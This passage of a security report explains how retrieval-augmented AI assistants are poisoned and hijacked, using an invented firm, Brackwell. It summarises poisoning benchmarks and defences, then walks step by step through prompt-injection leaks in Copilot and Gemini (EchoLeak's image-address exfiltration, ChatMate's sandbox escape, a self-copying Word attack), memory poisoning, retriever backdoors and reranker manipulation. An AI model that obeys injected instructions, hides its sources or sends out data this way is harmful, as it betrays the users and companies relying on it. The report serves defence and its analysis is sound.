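A refusal is easier to notice than a false answer, and a buyer who gets a refusal will probably ask a colleague. Jamming is therefore a poor way to steal an invoice payment, but it would suit someone who wants to hide information, such as a record of complaints about their own deliveries.

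### The RAG Security Bench

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built the RAG Security Bench to test the attacks under the same conditions. It covers 13 attacks and seven defences. Seven of the attacks aim to produce a chosen answer, three stop the system from answering a question, and three make it refuse when a trigger appears. The 15 datasets consist of five standard question sets and ten versions of these with extra correct passages.

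By default, the system retrieved five passages and answered with GPT-4o-mini. Each type of attack had 100 target questions, and the researchers averaged the results of five runs. Judging by the retrieval scores, they planted five texts per question, even for CorruptRAG, which was designed to need only one.

Small technical choices can affect an attack's success as much as the choice of attack. PoisonedRAG reached 62% success on Natural Questions here, compared with 97% in its original paper, partly because GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the planted text, often failed to produce a convincing falsehood. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages instead, success rose to 84%. Another attack, Phantom, went from 0% to 97% when the researchers changed the similarity measure from cosine to the dot product, which also rewards embeddings with a large magnitude.

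#### Adding correct passages

The extra datasets test whether plentiful correct information dilutes the poison. For each target question, the researchers added either five or 30 passages that supported the right answer. Success on Natural Questions fell sharply:

| Attack | Original | 5 correct passages added | 30 correct passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
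| CorruptRAG, template | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Jamming, blocker written by a language model | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| AgentPoison (refusal on a trigger) | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The added passages worked partly by crowding out the planted ones. With five added, PoisonedRAG's texts held on average about 2.4 of the five places and the rewritten CorruptRAG's texts held two. CorruptRAG still succeeded half the time, because its text is written to discredit the passages around it. On MS-MARCO, its success rate was still 0.44 after the researchers added 30 correct passages.

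These figures probably overstate how much ordinary repetition protects a company. GPT-4o-mini wrote the added passages, and the researchers put the target question in front of each one, as PoisonedRAG does to rank high. The defender effectively knew which questions the attacker had chosen. Brackwell's training slides and staff newsletter might repeat the rule on bank details, but nobody worded them to match a buyer's question.

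#### Defences

The benchmark also pitted the seven defences against every attack. The table gives success rates on the original Natural Questions, so lower is better for the defender:

| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, rewritten | Jamming, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before searching | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
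| Perplexity filter | Drops text that reads unnaturally | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Norm filter | Drops text with unusually long embeddings | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| InstructRAG | Has the model judge the passages, and use its own knowledge if they don't help | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| AstuteRAG | Merges the passages with the model's own knowledge | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately, then combines | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
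| TrustRAG | Groups the passages, discards suspect ones, then also uses the model's own knowledge | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Paraphrasing and the two filters had almost no effect. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG defended well against jamming, since a model that can already answer the question can ignore a passage with instructions to refuse, but they were much weaker against false answers. RobustRAG cut the success rate of false-answer attacks by at least half, but the system still answered correctly less than half the time.

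TrustRAG otherwise looks like the best defense, but in many settings it was less accurate than an undefended system that was not under attack, usually by more than 20%. According to its logs, it often discarded all five retrieved passages, even when none of them were poisoned.

InstructRAG, AstuteRAG and TrustRAG would probably do worse on a company's private procedures than the table suggests, though the benchmark did not test this. All three defences draw on what the model learned in training, and the benchmark's questions are about public facts. A model with no usable passages can still say who starred in a famous film, but it can't know what is in section 7 of Brackwell's purchasing manual.

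### From the laboratory to a company

Brackwell would face a 60% or 90% risk only if several of the experiments' assumptions held, and some are more likely to hold than others.

The attacker has to be able to write to the knowledge base. The studies mostly justify this assumption by pointing to Wikipedia and other sites that anyone can edit, though Zou and colleagues also mention company insiders. At Brackwell, anyone who has the address of the invoice mailbox can write to the knowledge base, which probably affects the company's risk more than its choice of language model does.

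**The attacker has to guess the question**, but the exact wording matters less than one might expect. When Zou and colleagues planted passages for one wording and asked the question in others, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. InceptionRAG's two passages both appeared in the search results for 99.9% of reworded questions. Conversations are harder to attack. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues had a system rewrite each question based on the previous ones, planted passages were less effective because they no longer matched what the system searched for.

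Some questions are also much easier to guess than others. Every company that pays suppliers has staff who ask how to change bank details, so a thief could prepare for this question without knowing anything about Brackwell. Guessing what an engineer will ask about a particular valve would take inside knowledge, and the thief has less reason to try.

**The attacker may need to know the true answer.** The poisoned documents in CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG give the true answer and call it obsolete. ToxicRAG got the true answers to its benchmark questions by asking a language model, which wouldn't work for a private procedure. But an employee would know the answer, and an outsider could assume that Brackwell calls back on a known number because that advice is so common.

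**The planted text has to survive processing.** Most of the experiments put short, self-contained passages straight into the index, while real systems cut long documents into pieces. Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that existing attacks work only when the text avoids this processing, for instance because the document is short. They trained a model to write poison that survives it better. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a paper on defences, describes the resulting text as robust to processing, reranking and paraphrasing. A thief might not need such a model, because a three-line email would probably stay whole. A false rule inside a 40-page contract, however, could end up in a passage with unrelated clauses, which would lower the passage's similarity to the question.

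**The planted passage only has to get into the top $k$ alongside the true one, not outrank it.** In the ToxicRAG experiments, the most successful attack ranked a planted document first for fewer than half the questions. If Brackwell's thief plants one passage that scores 0.97, the results will be the planted passage, the 2021 procedure and the current procedure. The reranker may change their order, but the model will still receive all three and have to choose among them.

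#### When only one document is right

Once a planted passage is in the results, the outcome depends a good deal on how many other passages contradict it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute the success of attacks on the original Natural Questions partly to the fact that most questions retrieved only one correct passage. Correct passages are often scarce in company knowledge too, because companies try to keep each rule in one place so that nobody has to update several copies. Brackwell's rule on bank details, for example, is in section 7 of the manual. The original results, 0.62 for PoisonedRAG and 0.88 for the rewritten CorruptRAG, are therefore probably a better guide for Brackwell than the lower results with added passages.

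Brackwell could deliberately add copies of the rule, perhaps as a question-and-answer page for each payment procedure. That might help against poisoning, but every copy would have to be updated whenever the rule changed. The 2021 procedure is a copy that nobody updated, and it would support the false answer if its old rule happened to resemble the thief's version. Repetition is most attractive for a few rules that rarely change and are expensive to get wrong, such as the one on bank details.

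The effect of the model's own knowledge is harder to predict. Chang and colleagues note that language models favour claims that fit what they learned in training, which makes false answers about well-known facts harder to plant. This resistance should be weaker for Brackwell's internal procedures, which the model has learned nothing about. But the model has been trained on plenty of advice about payment fraud and might recognise that phoning the number in the request is dangerous. The benchmarks use questions with short factual answers, such as a name or a date, because these are easy to score. They provide little evidence about advice on a procedure, where the model's general knowledge could protect the buyer even if a planted passage is the only one that covers the point.

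### Newer models and other designs

Most of these results come from models that are now old. PoisonedRAG used models from around 2023, and the main runs of the RAG Security Bench used GPT-4o-mini. ToxicRAG appeared in September 2026 but used only small models. Two studies used models closer to current ones. Korn used GPT-5-mini, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues included Grok-4-Fast and Qwen-3.5-plus in their tests of InceptionRAG. None of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so how well those models resist poisoned documents is unknown.

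Korn's experiment best shows how a more recent model, GPT-5-mini, responds to a single poisoned document. He took 921 questions from the Natural Questions dataset for which the retriever found a correct passage in the top ten, and planted one rewritten CorruptRAG passage for each. Plain RAG then gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions that the system had answered correctly without an attack, even though the model also had correct evidence in its context.

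The same model, GPT-5-mini, did much better as a recursive language model, which loads a large body of text on the topic and writes code to search, split and compare it instead of reading a fixed list of passages. It gave the attacker's answer 24.4% of the time, and its accuracy without an attack was about the same as with plain RAG. Part of the gain may come from seeing more honest text, which Wikipedia has plenty of and Brackwell may not.

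Having several copies of the model debate was less useful. In MADAM-RAG, each copy reads one passage and then debates the others. Korn's version gave no answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack, though its differences from the original may explain part of the failure.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that planted text written for plain RAG also worked on many of the six more advanced designs they tried, and on agents that look up past solutions in a memory. One design, FLARE, resisted well because it skips the search when the model is confident of its own answer. This helps little with questions about a company's own rules, which the assistant has to look up.

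Better models will not necessarily solve the problem of poisoned documents. In the RAG Security Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted attacks much better than the other models, especially those that aim at a chosen answer, which suggests that developers can make a model less likely to accept what it retrieves. But InceptionRAG succeeded on 88.0% of the Natural Questions targets with Gemini 2.0 Flash and only 46.0% with the much smaller Llama-2-7B. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger model's skill at combining evidence. Llama-2-7B is also older and weaker in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning. Still, attacks that rely on the model to draw the conclusion should work better on models that reason well.

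## Instructions hidden in documents and memory

The false passages described so far work because the model treats them as true. Planted text can also contain instructions for the model. A thief might email Brackwell an ordinary invoice with an added request to include the supplier's payment history in the reply. A clerk would probably find the request odd and ignore it, but the assistant processes it along with the rest of the email and may comply.

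### Why a model can mistake text for an order

A language model writes by predicting the next token from all the tokens before it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that this process does not separate instructions from other text. The model is trained to carry out requests, and a request in an email looks much like one from the user.

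The model can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because many honest documents consist of instructions. Section 7 of the purchasing manual, for example, tells staff to phone the supplier. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary that follows a tutorial in the knowledge base, so the assistant has to obey the tutorial. Whether it should obey a given sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, and the assistant may not be able to tell either from the sentence itself.

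A false phone number does harm only if someone asks about bank details and acts on the answer. An injected instruction can involve anything the assistant can read or do, so the assistant may leak a file or alter a document without anyone being misled. The harm doesn't have to relate to the question. If the thief's email mentions holiday dates, a question about holidays could retrieve it and trigger a leak of payment records.

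RoyChowdhury and colleagues compared the two directly in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. In their scenario, a saleswoman at an invented company shares a false report that her region's sales have collapsed, while the genuine report shows growth. When the false report contained only figures and a conclusion, Copilot presented both versions with a link to each, so a director would have had reason to investigate. When the researchers added a sentence that gave the false report precedence over all other documents, Copilot stopped mentioning the genuine one. Another sentence made Copilot omit the citation, and one that marked the contents as confidential made it refuse to answer, although the director was allowed to see the genuine report.

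The same sentences work for any question on the topic, so this attacker doesn't have to guess the question as closely as PoisonedRAG's does. After the researchers added the sentence claiming precedence, Copilot's answers changed within 74 seconds in the smallest test and within seven minutes in the largest, while Copilot indexed the new files. The experiment shows that Copilot was vulnerable in 2024, but the researchers didn't measure how often the attack worked, so it can't be compared with poisoned documents on success rate.

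Copilot kept using a false report for about 42 seconds after the attacker deleted it, and the citation then led to a dead link. Even after that, any answer that a colleague had saved as a new document would keep the false figures in the knowledge base.

### Emails that leak data

A leak needs three things, which the software developer Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Brackwell's assistant has the first two, because it reads both the purchasing records and the invoice mailbox. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how an attacker can find the third. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack, which Ravia's team at the security company Aim Security discovered:

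1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Its instructions read like a request to the recipient and never mention an AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email as one of its sources.
3. The model follows the instructions and picks out the most sensitive information it has in view.
4. It writes that information into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally strips outside links from answers, but it missed this format.
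5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, and this service delivered the information to the attacker's server.

The email also included an instruction not to refer to it, so Copilot didn't cite it. The employee would have seen at most a broken image. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they do have to use Copilot.

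Ravia's team made the email long and introduced each section as a guide to a different office topic, such as leave or training, so that the email would appear in the search results for many questions. Each section became a separate passage, close to a different set of questions. The attacks in the previous section are limited by the need to guess the question, but this hardly affects a thief who doesn't care what the victim asks.

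Google's enterprise search had a similar flaw, called GeminiJack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Noma Security found it in June 2025 and told Google the same day. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, an attacker only had to send a document, calendar invitation or email containing hidden text. SC Media describes how, when an employee later used the search, this text could make Gemini look up whatever the attacker wanted and put the results into an image address, which the browser then requested from the attacker's server.

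The newest case became public on December 3, 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reports three more zero-click ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The same research team, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, found them, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes them. In one, Bing fetched the image and passed on the stolen data. In another, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link, and a Microsoft background service opened the link. The third used the sandbox where Copilot runs code, which was supposed to have no access to outside networks. The researchers showed each route working separately but not all three together.

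Taler (2026) describes SearchLeak, a related attack that needs one click and could steal emails, meeting details and login codes from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The Next Web reports that Taler had earlier used the same one-click technique against the consumer version of Copilot, and that Microsoft fixed that flaw in January 2026, five months after learning of it.

ChatMate, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, gave the attacker an ongoing connection rather than a single leak. The security company Rubrik demonstrated it in Tokyo in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. A victim uploaded an ordinary-looking document to Copilot, and instructions hidden in the document made Copilot break out of its code sandbox and open a channel to the attacker. The sandbox had no internet access, but the machine running it did. The attacker could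 then type requests, for example for every document containing a password, and the victim's Copilot answered them. The victim saw only a harmless reply about the uploaded document.

### Documents that infect other documents

Injected instructions can also spread from one document to another. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a blog post by the researcher Håkon Måløy, shows this in Copilot for Word. An employee writing a financial report gives Copilot an external market analysis as a source. Hidden instructions in the analysis make Copilot change figures in the report and copy the instructions into it. When a colleague uses the finished report as a source for another one, Copilot does the same to the new report.

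Cleaning up after such an attack would take more than deleting the original poisoned document, because the copies no longer depend on it. The copies also sit in files that trusted colleagues wrote, so a check on who created a document would not catch them. The attack spreads only if people reuse each other's files with Copilot. Måløy showed that this spread is possible but did not measure how far it would go in a real company.

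### Demonstrations and real use

Researchers found all of the flaws in this table, and none has a known victim.

| Case and date made public | Way in | What the attacker could do | Vendor's response | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfusedPilot, 2024 | File shared by an employee | Hide the true answer, remove the citation or block the question | Microsoft contacted the researchers | None; the company was invented |
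| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), June 2025 | Email | Steal anything in Copilot's context | Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| GeminiJack, 2025 | Email, invitation or shared document | Steal the results of a chosen search | Google patched it | None known |
| Måløy's Word attack, July 2026 | Document used as a source | Alter figures and spread to new files | Two fixes, but the attack still worked in July 2026 | None known |
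| ChatMate (CVE-2026-32193), 2026 | Uploaded document | Question the victim's Copilot directly | Microsoft fixed it in April 2026 | None known |
| ReLeak (three CVEs), December 2026 | Email | Steal emails, documents and financial data | Microsoft fixed one route in September and two in November 2026 | None known to the researchers |

CVE numbers identify entries in a public register of software flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Microsoft approached the ConfusedPilot researchers after they presented their work at the DEF CON security conference.

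Headlines about these cases are often more alarming than the evidence justifies. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* calls ReLeak a campaign to steal data from victims, but it attributes the work to researchers and mentions no evidence of real attacks. Reddy and Gujral (2025) use "real-world" in the subtitle of *EchoLeak* because the flaw was in a product that companies were using. Their timeline records no attackers exploiting the flaw.

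Still, a lack of known victims is weaker evidence that no attacks occurred here than it would be for ransomware, which victims notice. A successful EchoLeak attack would have looked like a broken image. Microsoft ran the servers that the stolen data had to pass through, so it could probably check for attacks, and its statement that no customers were affected carries some weight. Smaller companies that build their own assistants may not keep the records needed to check.

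People outside research plant instructions, though most documented cases involve self-promotion rather than theft. Job applicants hide them in résumés, as the Duke figures showed, and companies have started planting them in AI assistants' memory.

### Memory poisoning

Many assistants now keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferred format, current projects and standing requests. Memory poisoning means getting a false fact or an instruction into those notes, which the assistant then treats as the user's preference. The poisoned note can influence every later conversation, even if the user never sees the original source again, and it remains after the source is deleted.

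An attacker can hide an instruction in a document, persuade the user to paste in a prompt, or supply a link that opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using such links to promote themselves, a practice it named "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The links usually sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page, and some arrived by email. The prompt asked the assistant to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

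Microsoft's researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and marketing. Every prompt contained wording meant to make its influence last, and some also put whole paragraphs of advertising into the assistant's memory. One prompt came from a security vendor, and another promoted a web address that people could easily confuse with a well-known site. The researchers traced the practice to free tools, including a ready-made software package and website plugins, whose sellers describe them as a way to get AI assistants to cite a site more often.

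All 31 were real businesses, and Microsoft identified no criminals among them. At Brackwell, a buyer might click such a button on a valve supplier's blog and forget about it. Weeks later, when the buyer asks the assistant which suppliers to approach for a quote, the answer could favour that supplier. The supplier has the same aim as in ranking manipulation, but influences the answers of one user at a time.

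The study shows that companies are trying this, but not how often it works. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the notes, or whether any recommendation changed. It said that results varied by assistant and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It also did not say how many links it reviewed, so the 50 prompts can't be turned into a rate. Microsoft concluded that the practice was probably already widespread, but its evidence for that is the variety of companies involved and the easy availability of the tools. The companies presumably think the method works at least sometimes, but marketers also pay for methods that don't work.

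Researchers have shown that attackers can use poisoned memory to steal data, not just to advertise. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, now patched, including one that combined lasting instructions with data theft. A leak through a poisoned memory could continue as long as the memory remains stored, whereas the EchoLeak email had to appear in the search results each time.

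### Four kinds of defence

Filters are meant to catch injected instructions before the model reads them. Microsoft's filter failed against EchoLeak and, a year and a half later, against ReLeak. Ravia attributes part of the problem to a shortage of real injected prompts to train filters on. David C points to a more basic problem, that attacks can be rephrased in endless ways, and advises particular caution about lists of forbidden phrases. Filtering is harder still because normal business writing also contains instructions, such as the constant requests from Brackwell's suppliers to send, confirm and update things. A filter for outside text might also miss the prompt in a "Summarize with AI" link, because it arrives as though the user had typed it.

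Software can also mark which parts of the prompt came from outside. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping such text in labels and telling the model never to carry out commands between them. David C cites Microsoft work in which marking the data made injection harder. But labels alone can't block these commands, so the model has to learn to respect the labels.

Developers can therefore train models to rank instructions by source, with the system's owner first, the user second and retrieved text last. The training uses examples where these sources conflict and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. It would help most with blatant commands. ConfusedPilot's sentences are a harder test because some look like ordinary facts about a document. One states that the false report is the most recent and that other information is out of date, much as CorruptRAG's planted passages do.

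The fourth approach is to limit what the model can do when it obeys the wrong text, since it sometimes will. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software, outside the model, and quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. A supplier can't open Brackwell's payment history or edit its supplier records, so under this rule the assistant couldn't either while a supplier's email is in its prompt. The software would enforce this by checking where each passage came from, regardless of the email's wording.

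This protection makes an assistant less useful, because much of its value comes from combining outside and inside information. A buyer who asks whether a new invoice matches past orders needs the model to read both. Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft reportedly let customers keep outside communications away from Copilot, though this made it somewhat less useful. A company could instead let the assistant compare the invoice with past orders but stop it from loading outside images, sending messages or changing records in that session.

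Limiting the model's powers also does not stop it from giving a misleading answer. In the ConfusedPilot test, Copilot only read files and replied to the person who asked, which any useful assistant must be able to do, so the director would still have seen only the false figures. Preventing this requires checking the answer or its sources.

### Whether the flaw can be patched

Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the NCSC once suggested prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. The attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare because programmers learned to use parameterised queries. These send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

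David C now argues that the comparison is dangerous because it encourages people to wait for a similar fix. A parameterised query works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model doesn't, so filters, labels and training can only imitate the separation. David C describes the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". A company can make attacks less likely to succeed and limit the damage, but if it can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

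Ravia had been more hopeful a few months earlier, using a different comparison. Programmers made little progress against memory errors as a broad class, but once they had singled out the stack overflow, they could build a protection that stops most attacks of that kind. Ravia proposes a similarly narrow category for language models, the "scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it. Software could look for that pattern without judging whether an email sounds suspicious. Ravia's employer sells such protection, but the idea also fits David C's advice, since both rely on where text came from.

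The lack of a built-in boundary between instructions and data doesn't prove that training can't create a dependable one. Models have no built-in boundary between languages either, and they seldom answer an English question in French. But a prompt injection defence has to hold against an adaptive attacker, who keeps changing a failed attempt until it succeeds, whereas nobody is searching for the one English sentence that would make a model answer in French.

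Recent results against adaptive attackers mostly support the NCSC. Måløy reported the Word flaw to Microsoft on March 6, 2026. Microsoft released a new editing feature on April 3, and on April 9 Måløy confirmed that it stopped the original prompt, but a new prompt that manipulated financial figures got through the same day. On July 14 Microsoft moved the feature to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the even newer GPT-5.6. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, also reports that the two fixes left the underlying flaw open. A general model upgrade isn't the same as training aimed at this problem, so its failure doesn't show that such training would fail too.

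The ReLeak researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts. TechRadar reports that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but obeyed when the researchers presented the same request as a routine business requirement. Some defences had evidently improved since EchoLeak, but the researchers got past them by rewording the request and finding new ways to send data out.

Vendors have had more success in closing those exits than in teaching models to ignore injected text. Microsoft's patch closed the EchoLeak route, so the ReLeak team had to find others. The Word flaw may have been so hard to fix because it doesn't need an exit, since the altered document is the one the user asked Copilot to produce.

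None of these results includes the number of attempts the attackers needed. An attack that works once in a thousand emails is a much smaller threat to a company than one that works every time, particularly if somebody notices the failed attempts. David C recommends logging what the model reads, writes and tries to do, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and the failures may show up first. Logging works best when attackers have to practise on the company's own assistant. A thief who buys a subscription to the same product can rehearse on a private account and send Brackwell only the version that works.

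## Manipulated rankings

The false passages and hidden instructions described so far have no effect until the retriever selects the document that contains them, so a document's rank matters as much as its content. The language model reads only the top $k$ passages, and a buyer who gets a list of ten valve suppliers will probably phone the first two or three. A correct document that ranks too low to be included has almost no influence.

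### How one passage displaces another

Suppose a buyer asks Brackwell's assistant which suppliers may deliver valves for steam lines. The answer is in the approved supplier list, and the retriever returns three passages. A supplier that isn't on the list then adds a sentence to its brochure that closely matches the buyer's question.

| Passage | Cosine before the edit | Cosine after the edit |
|---|---|---|
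| Minutes of the steam-line project | 0.88 (1st) | 0.88 (1st) |
| Maintenance guide for steam valves | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.84 (3rd) |
| Approved supplier list | 0.81 (3rd) | 0.81 (4th, not retrieved) |
| Supplier's brochure | 0.74 (4th, not retrieved) | 0.86 (2nd) |

Nobody touched the approved list, and its score is the same as before, but the language model no longer sees it.

Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, define the rank of a document $d$ for a question $q$ as the number of candidates that score higher:

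$$\mathrm{Rank}(q,d)=\sum_{d'\in\mathcal{D}_q}\mathbb{I}\big[f(q,d')>f(q,d)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_q$ is the set of candidates and $f$ is the function that scores relevance. A document is in the top $k$ if fewer than $k$ others score higher. With $k = 3$, the approved list dropped out of the top $k$ when the number of documents scoring higher rose from 2 to 3. An attacker can change any part of this formula, whether the text of a document, the question, or the scoring function, which in a recommender depends on people's ratings and clicks.

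### Routes to a better rank

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Who might have it at Brackwell |
|---|---|---|
| A passage tuned to lie near many questions | Write access to the knowledge base, and usually a copy of the embedding model | Anyone who can email the invoice mailbox |
| An altered question | Influence over what the user or the assistant searches for | Whoever writes a link or template that fills in the question |
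| A retriever with a hidden trigger | Control of the embedding model or of its training examples | The software vendor, or customers if their tickets become training data |
| Text aimed at the reranker | Write access to one document that the retriever already finds | A supplier, through its brochure |
| Fake ratings or clicks | Several accounts, or one that the software counts several times | Employees |

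Each PoisonedRAG passage copies one question, but an attacker can also target many questions with one passage, because questions on the same subject have similar embeddings. Bigdeli and colleagues describe an earlier attack that sorts likely questions into clusters and then swaps words in a passage until the retriever returns it for many questions in a cluster. A few such passages were enough to mislead the retriever, even on subjects outside the attacker's sample. The attacker needs the embedding model to calculate which swaps help, and passages tuned on one model work poorly on others. These limits give less protection to a company that uses one of the many embedding models that are free to download.

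An attacker can manipulate rankings by altering the question, without changing the knowledge base. In the earlier bank-details example, the question's embedding was (2, 1, 2), and the supplier's email came third with a cosine of 0.73. If extra words moved the question to (1, 2, 3), the email would score 0.96 and come first, while the current procedure would drop from 0.89 to 0.80. The extra words could come from a pre-filled link, like those behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons, or from a web page that leads an agent to choose different search terms. This method affects only searches that contain the extra words, so it suits an attacker with a particular victim in mind.

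An attacker who controls the retriever can build in a hidden trigger by adding pairs of questions and passages to the training examples. Every added question contains a certain phrase, and every matching passage resembles the attacker's own text. The retriever learns to connect the two, and handles questions without the phrase normally. The trigger attacks described earlier, such as AgentPoison, put the poison in stored documents, which a company can inspect. This attack changes the model's parameters instead, so inspecting the documents would reveal only an ordinary-looking passage that ranks strangely high for some questions. The phrase could be a competitor's name, so that ordinary users would set off the trigger. The main ranking experiments of 2026 tested text-based attacks on unmodified models, so they don't show how often such a trigger would work.

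Recommenders that learn from behaviour can also be manipulated with fake activity. Suppose 40 employees opened the purchasing manual, 12 of them also opened the approved supplier list, and 3 opened the brochure. The software recommends the list to anyone who reads the manual. Ten fake accounts that open both the manual and the brochure would raise the brochure's count from 3 to 13, and the software would recommend it instead. Fake accounts are easy to create on a shopping site but harder in a company, where each account belongs to a named employee. A script running under one employee's account could still have the same effect if the software counts clicks rather than people.

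### Instructions to the reranker

A reranker built on a language model reads the candidate documents as part of its prompt, so a document can contain an instruction to the model. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated and extended an earlier study of two such instructions. One tells the model to name the marked document as the most relevant, and the other redefines relevance so that the marked document fits. They inserted the instruction into a candidate that the model had not chosen before and counted the attack as successful if that candidate then came first. They ran up to 4,096 cases per setting, in which the model compared two documents, picked the best of four, or put four in order.

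Most models followed the inserted instruction. When it was at the end of a web passage, GPT-4.1-mini chose the marked document in 97.5% to 100% of cases, whether it compared two documents or picked from four. Larger models were usually easier to manipulate. The attack tended to work less well in longer documents, perhaps because the instruction made up a smaller share of the text.

The exception was Flan-T5, an older family of Google models, against which attacks succeeded only about 3% of the time. Flan-T5 reads the whole input with a separate encoder before it writes anything, and Yin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this makes it less likely to follow the last instruction in the input. Flan-T5 also failed to produce a ranked list in the required format, with or without an attack, so part of its resistance may come from being worse at following instructions in general.

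A second experiment measured the damage to search quality. Word matching found candidate documents for each question, and the model reranked the best 100. Search quality was scored with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the most relevant documents are at the top of the first ten results.

| Ranker | No attack | Every irrelevant candidate tells the model to choose it |
|---|---|---|
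| Word matching, no reranker | 0.51 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Under attack, the large rerankers did far worse than having no reranker. But this is a worst case, because the researchers put the instruction into all the irrelevant candidates and none of the relevant ones. A supplier with one brochure can push at most one document out of the top ten, though that may be enough for its purposes. The table also suggests using Flan-T5-XL as a precaution. It has 3 billion parameters and scored only about 0.05 lower on ranking quality than the best model tested.

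### One added sentence

A document can rise in a ranking without containing instructions to the ranker. CRAFT, an attack by Bigdeli and colleagues, inserts about 20 tokens into a document without changing the original wording. Given the question and the top five results, a language model generates sentences that contain related terms but do not answer or repeat the question. The ranker then scores the document with each sentence in each possible position. The researchers trained a second language model on the best sentences, then trained it further on pairs in which one sentence had lifted a document into the top ten and the other had narrowly failed to do so.

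They tested CRAFT on MS MARCO, choosing documents that a small ranker called MiniLM had placed either at 51–100 or at the very bottom, at 996–1000. They then checked whether text tuned against MiniLM also fooled other rankers:

| Ranker under attack | Reached the top ten from the 51–100 group | Reached the top ten from the 996–1000 group |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 44.5% | 22.2% |
| DistilRoBERTa, a similar type | 43.1% | 23.5% |
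| Qwen3-Embedding, which compares embeddings | 27.6% | 4.6% |
| RankZephyr, a language model that reorders lists | 19.0% | 5.6% |

The best earlier attack moved 12.2% of the bottom group into MiniLM's top ten. CRAFT moved 56.9% on another set of questions, from the TREC 2019 search competition, so the rate depends heavily on the questions.

Bigdeli and colleagues say that the trained model needs no further access to the target, but their test procedure still uses a ranker to score every candidate sentence and keeps the best one. The MiniLM figures therefore apply to an attacker who can keep querying the ranker. The other rows are a better guide to attacks practised on a different model. The documents in the bottom group were also already among the 1,000 candidates. A company reranker may receive only 20 or 50, so a document in 996th place would not reach it. For Brackwell, the figures for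 documents that start near the top are more relevant.

### Making a document disappear

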